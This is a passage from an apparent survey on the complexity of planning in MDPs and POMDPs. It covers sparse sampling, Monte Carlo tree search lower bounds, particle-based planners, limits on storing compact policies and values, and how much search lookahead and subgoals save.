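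where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and continuing optimally. If two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.7 and τ is 0.1, the state is worth 0.831, and the agent takes the better action with probability 0.73. The formula replaces the maximum, which has a kink where two actions are equally good, with a smooth curve.

Their algorithm, SmoothCruiser, exploits this smoothness. Close to any point, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, and the error of the straight-line approximation grows only with the square of the distance. To estimate a state's value to within ε, SmoothCruiser can therefore start from estimates of the actions' values that are only accurate to about √ε, which takes around 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². It then corrects the result by sampling one action and simulating what follows. These rough estimates are built from still rougher ones at the next level, and the exponent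 of 1/ε halves each time, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. The numbers of samples multiply across levels, so the exponents add up to at most 2, and one estimate of a state's value takes at most about 1/ε² simulator calls. SmoothCruiser needs about 1/ε² such estimates at the root, so the total is about 1/ε⁴ calls, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent stays at 4 however close γ is to 1.

This is compatible with the hidden-leaf theorem because the bonus makes the leaf unimportant. In a tree with 22 levels, with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that heads straight for the leaf loses about 0.62 points by giving up its bonus at every step, and the leaf is worth only about 0.1 points. The leaf raises the value of the root by less than two millionths of a point, so a planner with an accuracy of 0.1 can ignore it.

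The advantage disappears if we use the algorithm to solve the original problem, without the bonus. Grill and colleagues show that the bonus changes a state's value by at most τ ln k/(1 − γ). With two actions and γ = 0.9, τ must be below about 0.0144 to guarantee a change of at most 0.1. At that τ, the algorithm uses the straight-line shortcut only for target errors below about 0.00037, and for larger errors it falls back on a version of sparse sampling. Grill and colleagues call the algorithm impractical in most situations and offer it as an explanation of why such bonuses make planning easier.

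Dam improves the power from 4 to 3 by approximating the smooth formula with a parabola instead of a straight line. In general, if the approximation error shrinks as the β-th power of the distance, the number of simulator calls grows as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2+\frac{2}{\beta-1}}.$$

A straight line has β = 2 and a parabola has β = 3. Dam also allows a bonus that accounts for which actions are similar. The constants get worse as the bonus gets smaller, so this result doesn't give a better bound for ordinary MDPs either.

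All these bounds still grow with the number of actions. Meunier and colleagues removed this dependence for problems with an unpredictability bonus by sampling actions as well as next states. One version of their method needs an expected number of samples that is polynomial in 1/ε, even with a continuous range of actions, but in their experiments it could become numerically unstable after many rounds. Another version remained stable, but the number of samples it needs grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε.

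### Searching the promising branches first

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. *Monte Carlo tree search* tries to do better by simulating one complete path at a time and using the results so far to choose the next path. In its best-known form, UCT, the program gives each action at a node the score

$$\bar{X}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}},$$

where X̄ is the average reward of earlier paths that took the action, n is the number of those paths, and p is the number of paths through the node. It follows the action with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for actions that the program has rarely tried.

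UCT has worked well in practice, but Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, found a simple problem that misleads it badly. The agent can leave or stay at each of D steps. With D = 10, it earns 0.9 points for leaving at the first step, 0.8 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. If it never leaves, it earns 1 point. In simulation, staying longer earns less unless the agent stays through all ten steps.

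The scores show how long UCT takes to find the 1 point. Just before it does so, leaving at any given step has paid at least 1/D more than anything the program has seen from staying. The bonus for staying has to make up the difference. If m paths have stayed at that step, the bonus is large enough only if at least

$$e^{m/(2D^2)}$$

paths have reached the step. Once m is large enough, each step back towards the start requires exponentially more paths than the step after it. The total is therefore a tower of exponentials, e to the power e to the power and so on, whose height grows in proportion to D.

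The original proof contained a mistake in adding up the exponents, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected. They also extended the result to the search rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games. That rule has a bonus that grows with the square root of p instead of its logarithm, so the requirement is milder. If m paths have stayed at a step, at least (m/(cD))² must have reached it, where c sets the size of the bonus. The number of paths before the program first finds the best reward is then at least

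$$2^{2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}.$$

For D = 20 and c = 2, this is 2^256, or about 10^77, although a tree of that depth has only about a million leaves. For plain UCT at D = 18, the corresponding formula gives a number with almost three trillion digits. (Some worked examples in the paper are larger than its own formulas allow. The figures here follow the formulas.)

These results describe the search rules alone. Orseau and Munos assume that the program starts by rating both actions equally and judges positions only by rewards it has reached in simulation. AlphaZero uses a trained network for both. The results also don't apply to a program that detects when it has fully explored a branch of a deterministic problem and never revisits it.

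According to Coquelin and Munos, the bonus is too small because the distribution of an action's rewards changes as the search below that action improves. One remedy they analyse, Flat-UCB, keeps a separate score for each leaf and gives every other node the highest score below it. This avoids the tower of exponentials, but the upper bound on its total loss still grows with the number of leaves, 2^D. By the hidden-leaf theorem, no selective search can do much better in the worst case.

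### Sampling when the state is hidden

In principle, sparse sampling also works for POMDPs, because a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the guarantee of Kearns and colleagues holds even for MDPs with infinitely many states. To simulate a step from a belief, a program can draw a state from that belief, simulate the action, draw an observation and update the belief with Bayes' rule. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of simulated steps is again about 10^1337, however many states and observations there are.

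This is consistent with the hardness results for hidden states. The PSPACE-completeness proof uses a horizon that grows with the problem, whereas the horizon here is fixed. Lusena and colleagues' proofs that approximation is hard need very large rewards or long horizons, and approximating a value is undecidable only without discounting. The practical obstacle is updating an exact belief with Bayes' rule, which requires computing a probability for every state.

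Most sampling planners therefore represent a belief by *particles*, a list of perhaps a thousand states that the agent might be in. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), by David Silver and Joel Veness, introduced a planner of this kind called POMCP. It starts each simulated path from a randomly drawn particle and applies the UCT rule to a tree of histories instead of states. After the agent acts and receives an observation, POMCP keeps the simulated states that produced the same observation. It needs only a simulator, and in Silver and Veness's experiments it handled a version of Battleship with about 10^18 states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56. But an MDP is a special case of a POMDP, so the leave-or-stay problem misleads POMCP too. POMCP can also run out of particles after an observation that its simulations rarely produced.

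DESPOT, which Adhiraj Somani, Nan Ye and colleagues presented in 2013, limits the tree in a different way. It draws a fixed number K of scenarios in advance, each consisting of a starting state and all the random numbers that the simulator will use. For any sequence of actions, a scenario produces only one sequence of observations. The tree therefore has at most K branches per action sequence, however many observations are possible. With two actions, ten observations and ten steps, a full tree has 20^10, or about 10^13, histories at the last step, while a tree built from 500 scenarios has at most 512,000. The number of action sequences still doubles with every step. Because a large plan can do well on the sampled scenarios by luck, DESPOT subtracts a penalty for the plan's size from its estimated value.

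A companion paper by Kearns and colleagues also reuses simulated paths, but considers only policies from a restricted class, such as those with limited memory. If the class is simple enough, the time needed to find a nearly best policy in it doesn't depend on the number of states. If a policy's behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters, a program can improve it gradually, and the time for each improvement grows only linearly with the horizon. This search can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

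Michael Lim and colleagues proved in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2023) that planning with enough particles gives nearly correct values with high probability. Their planner moves every particle forward with the simulator and weights it by the probability of the observation, so it has to be able to calculate that probability. The required number of particles doesn't depend directly on how many states or observations there are, but it does depend on how strongly the observations can shift the belief, because a thousand particles are of little use if an observation rules out nearly all of them. The guarantee covers only the replacement of beliefs by particles, and a planner that then searches the tree by sparse sampling still takes time exponential in the depth.

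## Can the right actions or values be worked out in advance and stored?

An agent doesn't have to plan at every step if someone has already worked out what it should do. The robot with thirty features has only two actions, so a table of its best actions needs one bit per state, or about 134 megabytes in total. With sixty features, the table would need 144 petabytes. If no passage is blocked, a short rule can replace the table. The robot uses its gripper in the key's room if it doesn't have the key and at the door if it does, and otherwise drives on.

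For problems in general, we can ask whether a small store of correct answers exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether an agent can read it quickly. The answers can differ. If an agent sees nothing, its best plan for 30 steps is a list of 30 actions, which is small and quick to read, but finding such lists is NP-complete. A lookahead program is also small, and a programmer can write one in an afternoon, but it may take longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. ("Small" here means polynomial in the length of the problem's description plus the number of steps, and "quickly" means in polynomial time.)

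We can't infer from the hardness of planning alone whether the right actions or values can be stored compactly. Liberatore (2004) points out in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* that even an undecidable question can have a one-bit answer.

### Unlimited preparation for a hidden-state problem

A corollary to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1987 PSPACE-completeness theorem addresses whether optimal actions for POMDPs can be worked out in advance and stored. Suppose someone spends unlimited time studying a POMDP given as explicit tables, then writes down a store of polynomial length. A fixed program reads the store and the agent's observations so far, and must name an optimal action in polynomial time. No such scheme works for every POMDP unless PSPACE equals the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*.

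The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. NP is part of the first level, since its questions ask whether there is a short proof that passes a quick check. Questions on the second level ask whether there is a short string x such that, for every short string y, a quick check of x and y succeeds. PSPACE contains questions with any number of alternations. Most specialists believe each further alternation allows harder problems, but nobody has proved it.

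The proof reuses the POMDP in which the agent and a coin set the variables of a quantified formula while one clause, chosen at random, stays hidden. The formula is true exactly when some policy succeeds every time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the scheme worked, every true formula would have a store that leads the program to success, whatever the coin flips and the hidden clause turn out to be.
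2. Any string that leads the program to success in all those cases proves that the formula is true, even if the string came from somewhere else.
3. The formula is therefore true exactly when there is a short string such that, for every sequence of coin flips and every clause, the program succeeds. Checking one such case takes polynomial time.

This is a question on the second level, and every PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula of this kind. With 100 variables, set alternately by the coin and the agent, the original question has 50 separate "there is" steps. The store would merge them into one by encoding the agent's answers to about 2.25 × 10^15 possible histories in a string of polynomial length.

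When the state is visible and the model is an explicit table, a policy small enough to store always exists. It lists one action for each state and time step, so if the horizon is written in unary, the policy is at most polynomially longer than the input. When compact rules describe the model instead, a table of actions can be exponentially longer than the problem description, and it is no longer clear whether a small enough policy exists.

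### Betting on a random formula

Liberatore answered it with a process in which the agent has to make one difficult bet:

1. Chance draws a long sequence of variables and negated variables, three at a time. Each group of three forms a clause, and together the clauses form a logical formula. The agent sees all of it.
2. The agent bets that the formula is satisfiable or that it is unsatisfiable.
3. Coin flips set the n variables.
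4. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2 points. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n+1) points if the random settings satisfy the formula and 1 point if they don't.

With ten variables, winning a bet on "satisfiable" earns 2,048 points. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the bet is worth 1 point, so the agent should take the 2 points instead. If even one of the 1,024 settings satisfies the formula, the bet is worth at least 2.999 points. The best policy therefore bets on "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

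The rules of this process depend only on the number of variables. The formula arises during the process and is part of the state, so a single policy must handle every formula with n variables. A small, quickly readable store of optimal actions would therefore contain the answer to every satisfiability problem of that size, and NP would lie inside P/poly. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, by a 1980 theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton. The result holds for any data structure that a program can read in polynomial time, and for policies that depend on the agent's history.

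However, this result holds only for exactly optimal policies. For ten variables, Liberatore's process draws 8,000 random clauses, enough for every possible formula to come up. Any given setting of the variables makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies all 8,000 with probability (7/8)^8000. There are 1,024 settings, so the probability that the formula is satisfiable is below 10^−460. An agent that always bets on "unsatisfiable" loses less than 10^−457 points on average compared with the best policy, and its policy is about as short as a policy can be.

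### A policy that has to convince a sceptic

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, closed this gap in 2002. It proved that, if a standard assumption holds, there are MDPs for which no small policy even comes close to the optimum. The proof starts from interactive proofs, also called Arthur-Merlin games. In these, a *verifier* with limited computing time flips coins and questions a *prover* with unlimited computing power, who wants to convince the verifier that the answer to some problem is "yes". Shamir's theorem, which Lusena and colleagues also used, implies that every PSPACE problem has a verifier that some prover always convinces if the true answer is "yes", and that no prover can convince, except with a tiny probability, if the answer is "no".

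In the MDP, the agent plays the prover. The state is the complete content of the verifier's memory, with one feature per bit. When it is the prover's turn, the agent's two actions send a 0 or a 1. At all other steps, the verifier flips a coin or continues computing, and the action has no effect. The agent's total reward is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The value of a starting state is therefore the highest achievable probability that the verifier accepts the problem written in that state.

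Suppose a small circuit that chose the agent's actions always achieved at least a thousandth of the best possible value. We could then decide whether the answer to a problem is "yes" by running the verifier against this circuit 10,000 times and answering "yes" if it accepts at least once. If the true answer is "yes", the chance that the verifier rejects every time is about 0.00005. If the true answer is "no", each run wrongly accepts with a probability of at most 2^−100, so the chance of wrongly answering "yes" is below 10^−26. Together, the circuit and the verifier would form a small circuit for the whole PSPACE problem. The same argument works for any polynomial factor in place of a thousand.

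So unless PSPACE lies inside P/poly, there are compact MDPs in which no small circuit gets within a polynomial factor of the best reward. Liberatore acknowledges that this result, by Allender and colleagues, improves on his by covering approximately optimal policies and by needing a weaker assumption. PSPACE contains NP, so it is even less likely to lie inside P/poly. With a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues extend their result to exponential factors.

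In these MDPs, each feature of the next state depends on a fixed number of earlier features, however large the problem is, and the reward depends on just one feature. Simple rules and rewards therefore don't guarantee a simple policy. They don't guarantee a simple value function either, because an agent with simple, accurate values could look one step ahead and choose the better of its two actions, which would amount to a simple policy.

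Liberatore showed that if P equals PSPACE, every compact MDP with a unary horizon has a small optimal policy, provided the policy may use the agent's history. A program could then compute the value of any next state in polynomial time, and any such program can be rewritten as a family of small circuits. So an unconditional proof that some of these MDPs have no small optimal policy of this kind would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which is a famous open problem.

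### Simple rules, complicated values

More recent papers compare how hard it is to represent a problem's rules, its best actions and its optimal values. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example that we can picture as a row of lights. Each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a point for each step on which all the lights are off. Flipping two lights never changes whether the number of lit ones is odd or even, so the agent can turn them all off only if it starts with an even number lit.

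A circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can compute what each action does. But the optimal values depend on whether the number of 1s in the state is odd or even, and theorists proved in the 1980s that no such circuit can compute this. In a broader class of problems, a pointer moves along the bits of the state, and the agent can use a step to flip the bit it points to. The agent reaches its reward sooner and collects more when fewer bits are wrong at the start. Computing the values therefore requires counting the wrong bits, which such circuits also cannot do.

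The difference is smaller than it sounds. A circuit can compute whether the number of lit lights is odd by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten layers for 1,024 lights. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that even neural networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the values in the broader class, because their units can add up many inputs at once. Feng and Zhong therefore constructed problems with larger gaps.

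In one, the state contains a logical formula. The agent can give up at the start for half a point, or set the variables one by one and earn a full point if the formula is true. The rules are again simple, but choosing the first action well requires knowing whether the formula is satisfiable. This resembles Liberatore's bet, but here a mistake loses half a point. Trying is worth either 1 point or nothing, so even a rough estimate of its value would show whether to try.

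In another example, the state contains a circuit such as "(A or B) and C" with the values of its gates still blank. Each action fills in one gate whose inputs are known, and the agent earns points once the output gate shows "true". The best policy is to fill in each gate once its inputs are known. But the value of the starting state depends on whether the output will be true, and determining that is P-complete.

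| Problem | Rules and rewards | Best actions | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off lights in pairs | Fixed number of layers | Fixed number of layers | More layers needed |
| Fill in the gates of a circuit | Fixed number of layers | Fixed number of layers | P-complete |
| Satisfy a formula or give up | Fixed number of layers | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Feng and Zhong suggest a hierarchy in which rules are easiest to represent, policies come next and values are hardest. This order can't hold in general. If a machine scrambles its state in a very complicated way at each step but gives a reward of 1 whatever happens, its rules are hard to represent and its values are trivial. But policies are never much harder to represent than values when each action has only a few possible results, because an agent can choose an action by looking one step ahead and comparing the values of the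 results.

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment with five simulated robots, including a hopper, a walker and a four-legged "ant". They trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to predict the next state, the reward and the value of each action. For all five robots, the relative error was much larger for the values than for the next states or rewards. Some of that error may reflect flaws in the target values, which were estimates of the optimal ones from an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm.

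### Values that take time to read

If a store is small but a single quick pass can't extract the answer, letting the reader compute for longer may help. An experiment tested this idea with language models. When engineers train a language model to solve mathematics problems by trial and error, they can use a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate from a partial solution the chance that the final answer will be correct. This estimate is a stored value, but for the model's current policy rather than the best possible one.

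A critic usually estimates value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is part of the reason such critics work poorly. A network probably can't compute a P-complete value function in one pass, however wide it is, but it can if it first writes out a long enough chain of reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of critic, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, to predict how often one fixed model succeeds. They trained each version ten times.

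The one-pass critics did not reliably improve with size, and their accuracy varied a lot between runs. The critics that reasoned first were more accurate at every size and improved as they grew. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.067 for a one-pass critic and 0.053 for a reasoning critic. On science questions, which neither had trained on, the errors were 0.058 and 0.030. When the critics had to pick the best of eight continuations, the one-pass critic was right 20% of the time and the reasoning critic 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

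These results fit the theory but don't confirm it. Nobody has shown that a model's chance of solving a school or competition problem is a P-complete function, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theory and practice. The reasoning critics also received hints, such as the model's average success rate. Without them, the error of an 8-billion-parameter critic rose from 0.051 to 0.058, so the hints account for part of the advantage. Training with a reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per round as the standard method, and the resulting model averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for training with a one-pass critic.

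### Finding the best policy that fits in memory

If the optimal policy is too large to store, a designer might look for the best policy that fits in a given amount of memory. Liberatore proved that deciding whether a policy below a given size reaches a given reward is NP^PP-complete when the rules are compact and the horizon is written in unary. Martin Mundhenk had already placed the search for the best small policy for hidden-state problems in the class NP^PP.

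A problem is in NP^PP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program could check quickly given instant answers to PP questions, which are about whether a majority of outcomes are favourable. Here the proof is the policy, and checking it means adding up its rewards over exponentially many possible futures, which is a PP question. The problem is as hard as anything in NP^PP because the agent may have to choose values for 30 variables in a formula so that, when chance then sets 30 more, at least half of the outcomes make the formula true.

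Limiting the size of the policy doesn't make the task much easier. The limited version's class, NP^PP, still contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, while the unlimited version is PSPACE-hard. Liberatore uses the gap between these classes to give a second proof that some optimal policies must be large. If every compact MDP had a small optimal policy, searching for small policies would also solve the unlimited version, and PSPACE would lie inside NP^PP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's corollary uses the same argument, with a string in place of the policy.

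Many algorithms look for a value function and derive the policy from it. Liberatore found that this is easier than searching for a policy directly if each action has only a few possible results, which a program can list. Deciding whether some policy earns a given reward and has a small value function is then complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The search is easier because a program can check a value function by confirming that each state's value agrees with the values of the states that can follow, then reading off the value at the start, whereas checking a policy requires adding up all possible futures.

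The easier search may end with a worse result, because a good policy can be small while its value function is not. Imagine a process that shows the agent a random formula, sets the variables by coin flips and pays 1 point if the formula comes out true. If the agent has nothing to decide, its policy takes no space at all. But the exact value of each state is the share of settings that satisfy the formula, and a small store of those numbers would put PP inside P/poly. (An agent that accepts a small error can estimate any one of them by sampling. Liberatore considers only exact value functions and leaves approximate ones as an open problem.)

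### When the values are known to be simple

Finding the right values can be hard even if we know that a tiny, quickly readable store exists. Suppose each pair of state and action comes with a list of d known numbers, its features, and the optimal value is always a weighted sum of them:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\theta_1\varphi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\,\varphi_d(s,a).$$

The weights θ are the same everywhere, so with 50 features the agent only has to store 50 numbers. If it could look up the exact values of 50 well-chosen actions, it could find the weights by solving 50 linear equations. But a simulator returns only next states and immediate rewards. To learn an action's value, the agent has to know how to act well afterwards, and for that it needs the weights.

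Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2021) that any planner that reliably finds near-optimal actions in such problems needs a number of simulator calls that is exponential in the number of features or in the horizon, whichever is smaller. Their proof uses the fact that a space with d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly so. The weights may point in any of these directions, and trying a wrong one reveals almost nothing about the right one.

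Their problems have exponentially many actions. Later work by Weisz and others showed that with a fixed number of actions, polynomially many simulator calls can be enough if the optimal state values are linear in the features. But a planner may need exponential time to work out the answer from those calls. Sihan Liu, Gaurav Mahajan and colleagues proved this in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), assuming that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for satisfiability. In their problems, an agent that earns a large reward has in effect found variable settings that satisfy a logical formula.

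### How much of this applies to a particular agent?

As with other worst-case results, we can conclude little from these theorems about one particular building. The ones about existence imply only that, for any polynomial limit on the size of the store, some large enough problem needs a store bigger than that limit.

They also require the store to give the right action in every possible state, whereas an agent that runs for 1,000 steps passes through at most 1,001 states. If the starting state is known and nothing is random, some list of 1,000 actions is a complete and optimal policy for that run, although it may be hard to find. A fixed list is no longer enough when chance affects which states the agent reaches. In the game against the verifier, the questions depend on coin flips, so nobody can tell in advance which of the exponentially many states the agent will meet.

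An agent might still do well if the difficult states were extremely rare, as they are in Liberatore's process. But Allender and colleagues point out that, because of a known link between worst-case and average-case difficulty, their MDPs can be chosen so that every small policy does very badly from a non-negligible share of the states. We can't determine from the theorems whether a real task is more like the bet or the game against the verifier, because that depends on the task.

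An agent can also store nothing and plan at each state it reaches. It then needs no policy for states it doesn't reach, but, as Liberatore notes, it faces a hard problem at every step instead of once before it starts.

In this sense, a planner with a simulator is a small but slow policy. If the discount factor and accuracy are fixed and no reward is above 1, sparse sampling even counts as "quick" by the definition used here, though it can take far too long in practice. This doesn't contradict the result about the verifier, because Allender and colleagues use different conditions. They cancel the discounting with a larger final reward, as Lusena and colleagues do for blind agents, and they ask for a fraction of the best possible total.

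Most practical systems compute and store approximate values in advance, then, at each decision, search a few steps ahead to compensate for the errors in those values.

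## How much search does an approximate value or a subgoal save?

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose stored values become ten times more accurate can search about 22 fewer steps ahead and keep the same performance guarantee. With two actions to choose from at each step, that makes the search about four million times smaller. Subgoals can save even more by splitting one long search into several short ones, but the agent needs suitable subgoals and must know the value of each.

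### Ending the search at a stored value

Suppose an agent looks d steps ahead and uses stored values to rate the states it could have reached by then. It takes the first action of the best plan and searches again from the next state. If no stored value is off by more than e, the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{d}e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof has three steps:

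1. A stored value counts only after d steps, so discounting shrinks its error to at most γ^d e. Averaging over chance events and picking the best action can't make the error larger.
2. The agent may overrate the action it takes by γ^d e and underrate the best action by the same amount. Its choice is therefore at most 2γ^d e worse than the best one.
3. It can lose this much at every step. With discounting, the losses add up to at most 2γ^d e × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the formula above.

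Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit the one-step version, 2γe/(1 − γ), to Singh and Yee.

The table shows how far ahead an agent must look to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 points when γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are two actions, each with a deterministic result.

| Largest error in the stored values | Steps of lookahead | Action sequences |
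|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 4.2 million |
| 0.005 | 1 | 2 |

The first row describes an agent with no stored knowledge. True values lie between 0 and 10, so a guess of 5 everywhere is off by at most 5. Guessing 0 everywhere, as Kearns and colleagues do in sparse sampling, leads to the same choices, because adding a constant to every stored value changes the rating of every d-step plan by the same amount.

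If each action has two possible results, the search has four branches per step instead of two, and a tenfold gain in accuracy shrinks it by a factor of more than 10^13. If γ = 0.99 and each action has only one possible result, the same gain shortens the search by 229 steps, but the agent has to look 459 steps ahead even when its values are accurate to within 0.05. The theorems on storage imply that for some problems, accurate values can't be stored compactly, so an agent can't always get the more accurate values further down the table.

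Learning accurate values can be difficult too. Many agents learn by repeatedly estimating what their current policy is worth and then improving it. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates a standard bound for this process, under which the final policy's loss can be as large as 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the estimation error. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in every round can leave the final policy's value 1.8 below the optimum.

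### A machine that never gets started

An agent can lose as much as the lookahead bound allows. For example, a machine might take two steps to start and then earn 1 point per step. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 8.1 points when off, 9 when halfway through starting and 10 when running. If the agent has stored the correct value for "off" but 9.5 for each of the other two states, e is 0.5.

If the agent looks two steps ahead, it can start the machine now and have it running at the end, or wait one step and have it halfway started. Both plans seem to be worth 0.81 × 9.5 = 7.695 points. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, it will face the same choice at every step and never start the machine. It then loses all 8.1 points, the loss the formula gives for d = 2. Looking one step further would prevent this, because only the plan that starts the machine immediately earns a point within three steps.

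Sikchi and colleagues give a smaller bound for longer lookahead, with 1 − γ^d in the denominator instead of 1 − γ, and *TD-M(PC)$^2$* repeats it. In this example the smaller bound is 4.26 points, so it can't be right for an agent that replans at every step, which is how Sikchi and colleagues define their policy. It does hold for an agent that carries out all d planned steps before searching again. If the smaller bound applied, 7 steps of lookahead would be enough to keep the loss below 0.1 for an error of 0.05, instead of 22. But if the machine took seven steps to start and then earned 0.1 points per step, an agent with seven steps of lookahead could lose 0.48.

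### When the model is wrong as well

So far, the agent has been able to predict correctly what its actions would do. Many agents have to search with a learned model, whose errors build up as they look further ahead. Let ε_m be the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event one step ahead. After t steps, its predictions can be off by t times as much. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and stored values between 0 and V_max, Sikchi and colleagues limit the resulting error in the value of a d-step plan to

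$$R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}t\gamma^{t}+\gamma^{d}\,d\,\varepsilon_m V_{\max}.$$

The stored values can add another γ^d e. For γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, V_max = 10 and a model error of one in a thousand, the limits on the total error are:

| Steps of lookahead | Stored values within 0.5 | Stored values within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.233 | 0.076 |
| 44 | 0.094 | 0.090 |

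A longer search improves the guarantee if the stored values are poor but weakens it if they are good. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the errors in the values outweigh those in the model. They expected this when an agent has little data, and lookahead improved learning in their experiments with simulated robots.

### Splitting a search into stretches

Lookahead with stored values still tries every action sequence from the present up to some depth. Subgoals can make a long search manageable even without stored values. A 40-step task with two possible actions at each step and no randomness has 2^40 possible plans, about 1.1 trillion. If we know that the best plan passes through seven particular states, one after every five steps, these states divide the task into eight stretches that a program can search separately. Each stretch has 2^5 = 32 possible plans, so the program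 examines 8 × 32 = 256 five-step plans.

Knowing even one state halfway through the plan would reduce the search to 2 × 2^20 plans, about two million. Richard Korf estimated an even larger saving in an early analysis, but *State-Space Search, Problem Reduction, and Iterative Deepening* showed that he had overestimated the cost of searching without a halfway state.

Usually we don't know exactly which states the best plan passes through. Suppose we have ten candidates at each of the seven boundaries. The program can then use backward induction, moving back one stretch at a time instead of one step. For each candidate, it tries 32 plans, adds to each plan's reward the recorded value of the candidate where it ends, and records the best total. It ignores plans that don't end at a candidate. With 70 candidates and the starting state, the program examines 71 × 32 = 2,272 plans.

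This count holds only if the program keeps the recorded values in memory. Otherwise, it would have to search the rest of the task again every time it reached a candidate. With ten reachable candidates at each boundary, it would search from 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^7 = 11,111,111 starting points and examine about 356 million plans.

If the agent keeps the values after the calculation, its next decision takes even less work. If it later starts from a different state that is also five steps from the first boundary, it only has to try 32 plans and look up the value of the candidate where each one ends.

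| What the program has | Plans it examines |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.1 trillion |
| Ten candidates per boundary, no memory for values | 356 million |
| Ten candidates per boundary, values kept during the calculation | 2,272 |
| The one right state at each boundary | 256 |
| Ten candidates with values stored from an earlier calculation | 32 |

Dividing a task into subgoals and storing the subgoals' values save work in different ways, and an agent can do the first without the second. If it performs the task only once, it gains nothing by keeping the values afterwards. If the goal moves, the stored values may be wrong, but the same subgoals may still divide the search well.

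If the number of candidates per boundary is fixed, the work grows only in proportion to the number of stretches. In *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, Knoblock (1991) showed that, under a set of assumptions, solving a problem at several levels of detail can reduce the search in this way, from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* states that these assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. Montgomery and Durfee, who attribute similar results to Korf (1987), showed that the time can become logarithmic if several agents solve the smaller problems in parallel.

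### When one number per subgoal is enough

The backward calculation finds the best plan if two conditions hold. First, some optimal plan must pass through a candidate at every boundary. If none does, the calculation finds only the best plan that goes through the candidates, which may be much worse. Second, each recorded value must belong to a complete state. Two arrivals can share a value only if the agent can earn as much from one as from the other.

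"Holds the key" describes only part of a state, and in the building with thirty yes/no features it is true in about 537 million states. Suppose the robot also has a battery, and can either reach the key after 5 steps with the battery empty or charge on the way and reach it after 10 steps with the battery full. The door is four steps from the key, and the robot earns 1 point if its next action after those steps opens the door. With γ = 0.9, holding the key is worth 0.9^4 = 0.656 points with a full battery and nothing with an empty one. At the start, the slow route is therefore worth 0.9^10 × 0.656 = 0.229 points and the fast one is worth nothing.

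If the robot stores one number v for "holds the key", it rates the fast route at 0.59v and the slow route at 0.35v. For any positive v, it picks the fast route and gets stranded, so it needs a separate number for each battery level.

The value of reaching a subgoal may also depend on time. If the building closes after 14 steps, the key is no use to a robot that arrives too late to open the door before then, even with a full battery. With ten battery levels and 40 possible arrival times, this one subgoal needs up to 400 numbers. One number would be enough if the door were certain to open and the robot had a charger with it and no deadline, because battery and time would then make no difference after the subgoal.

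A shared number can still be useful if the states it covers are nearly equal in value. In *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019), the agent stores one value for each group of similar states and searches h steps ahead before it looks one up. If states in the same group differ in value by at most ε, the stored numbers are off by at most

$$\frac{H}{h}\,\varepsilon$$

for a task of H steps. With 40 steps and stretches of five, that is 8ε, because the calculation relies on a shared number at the end of each stretch. With one-step lookahead it is 40ε.

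### When the agent can't see what it has achieved

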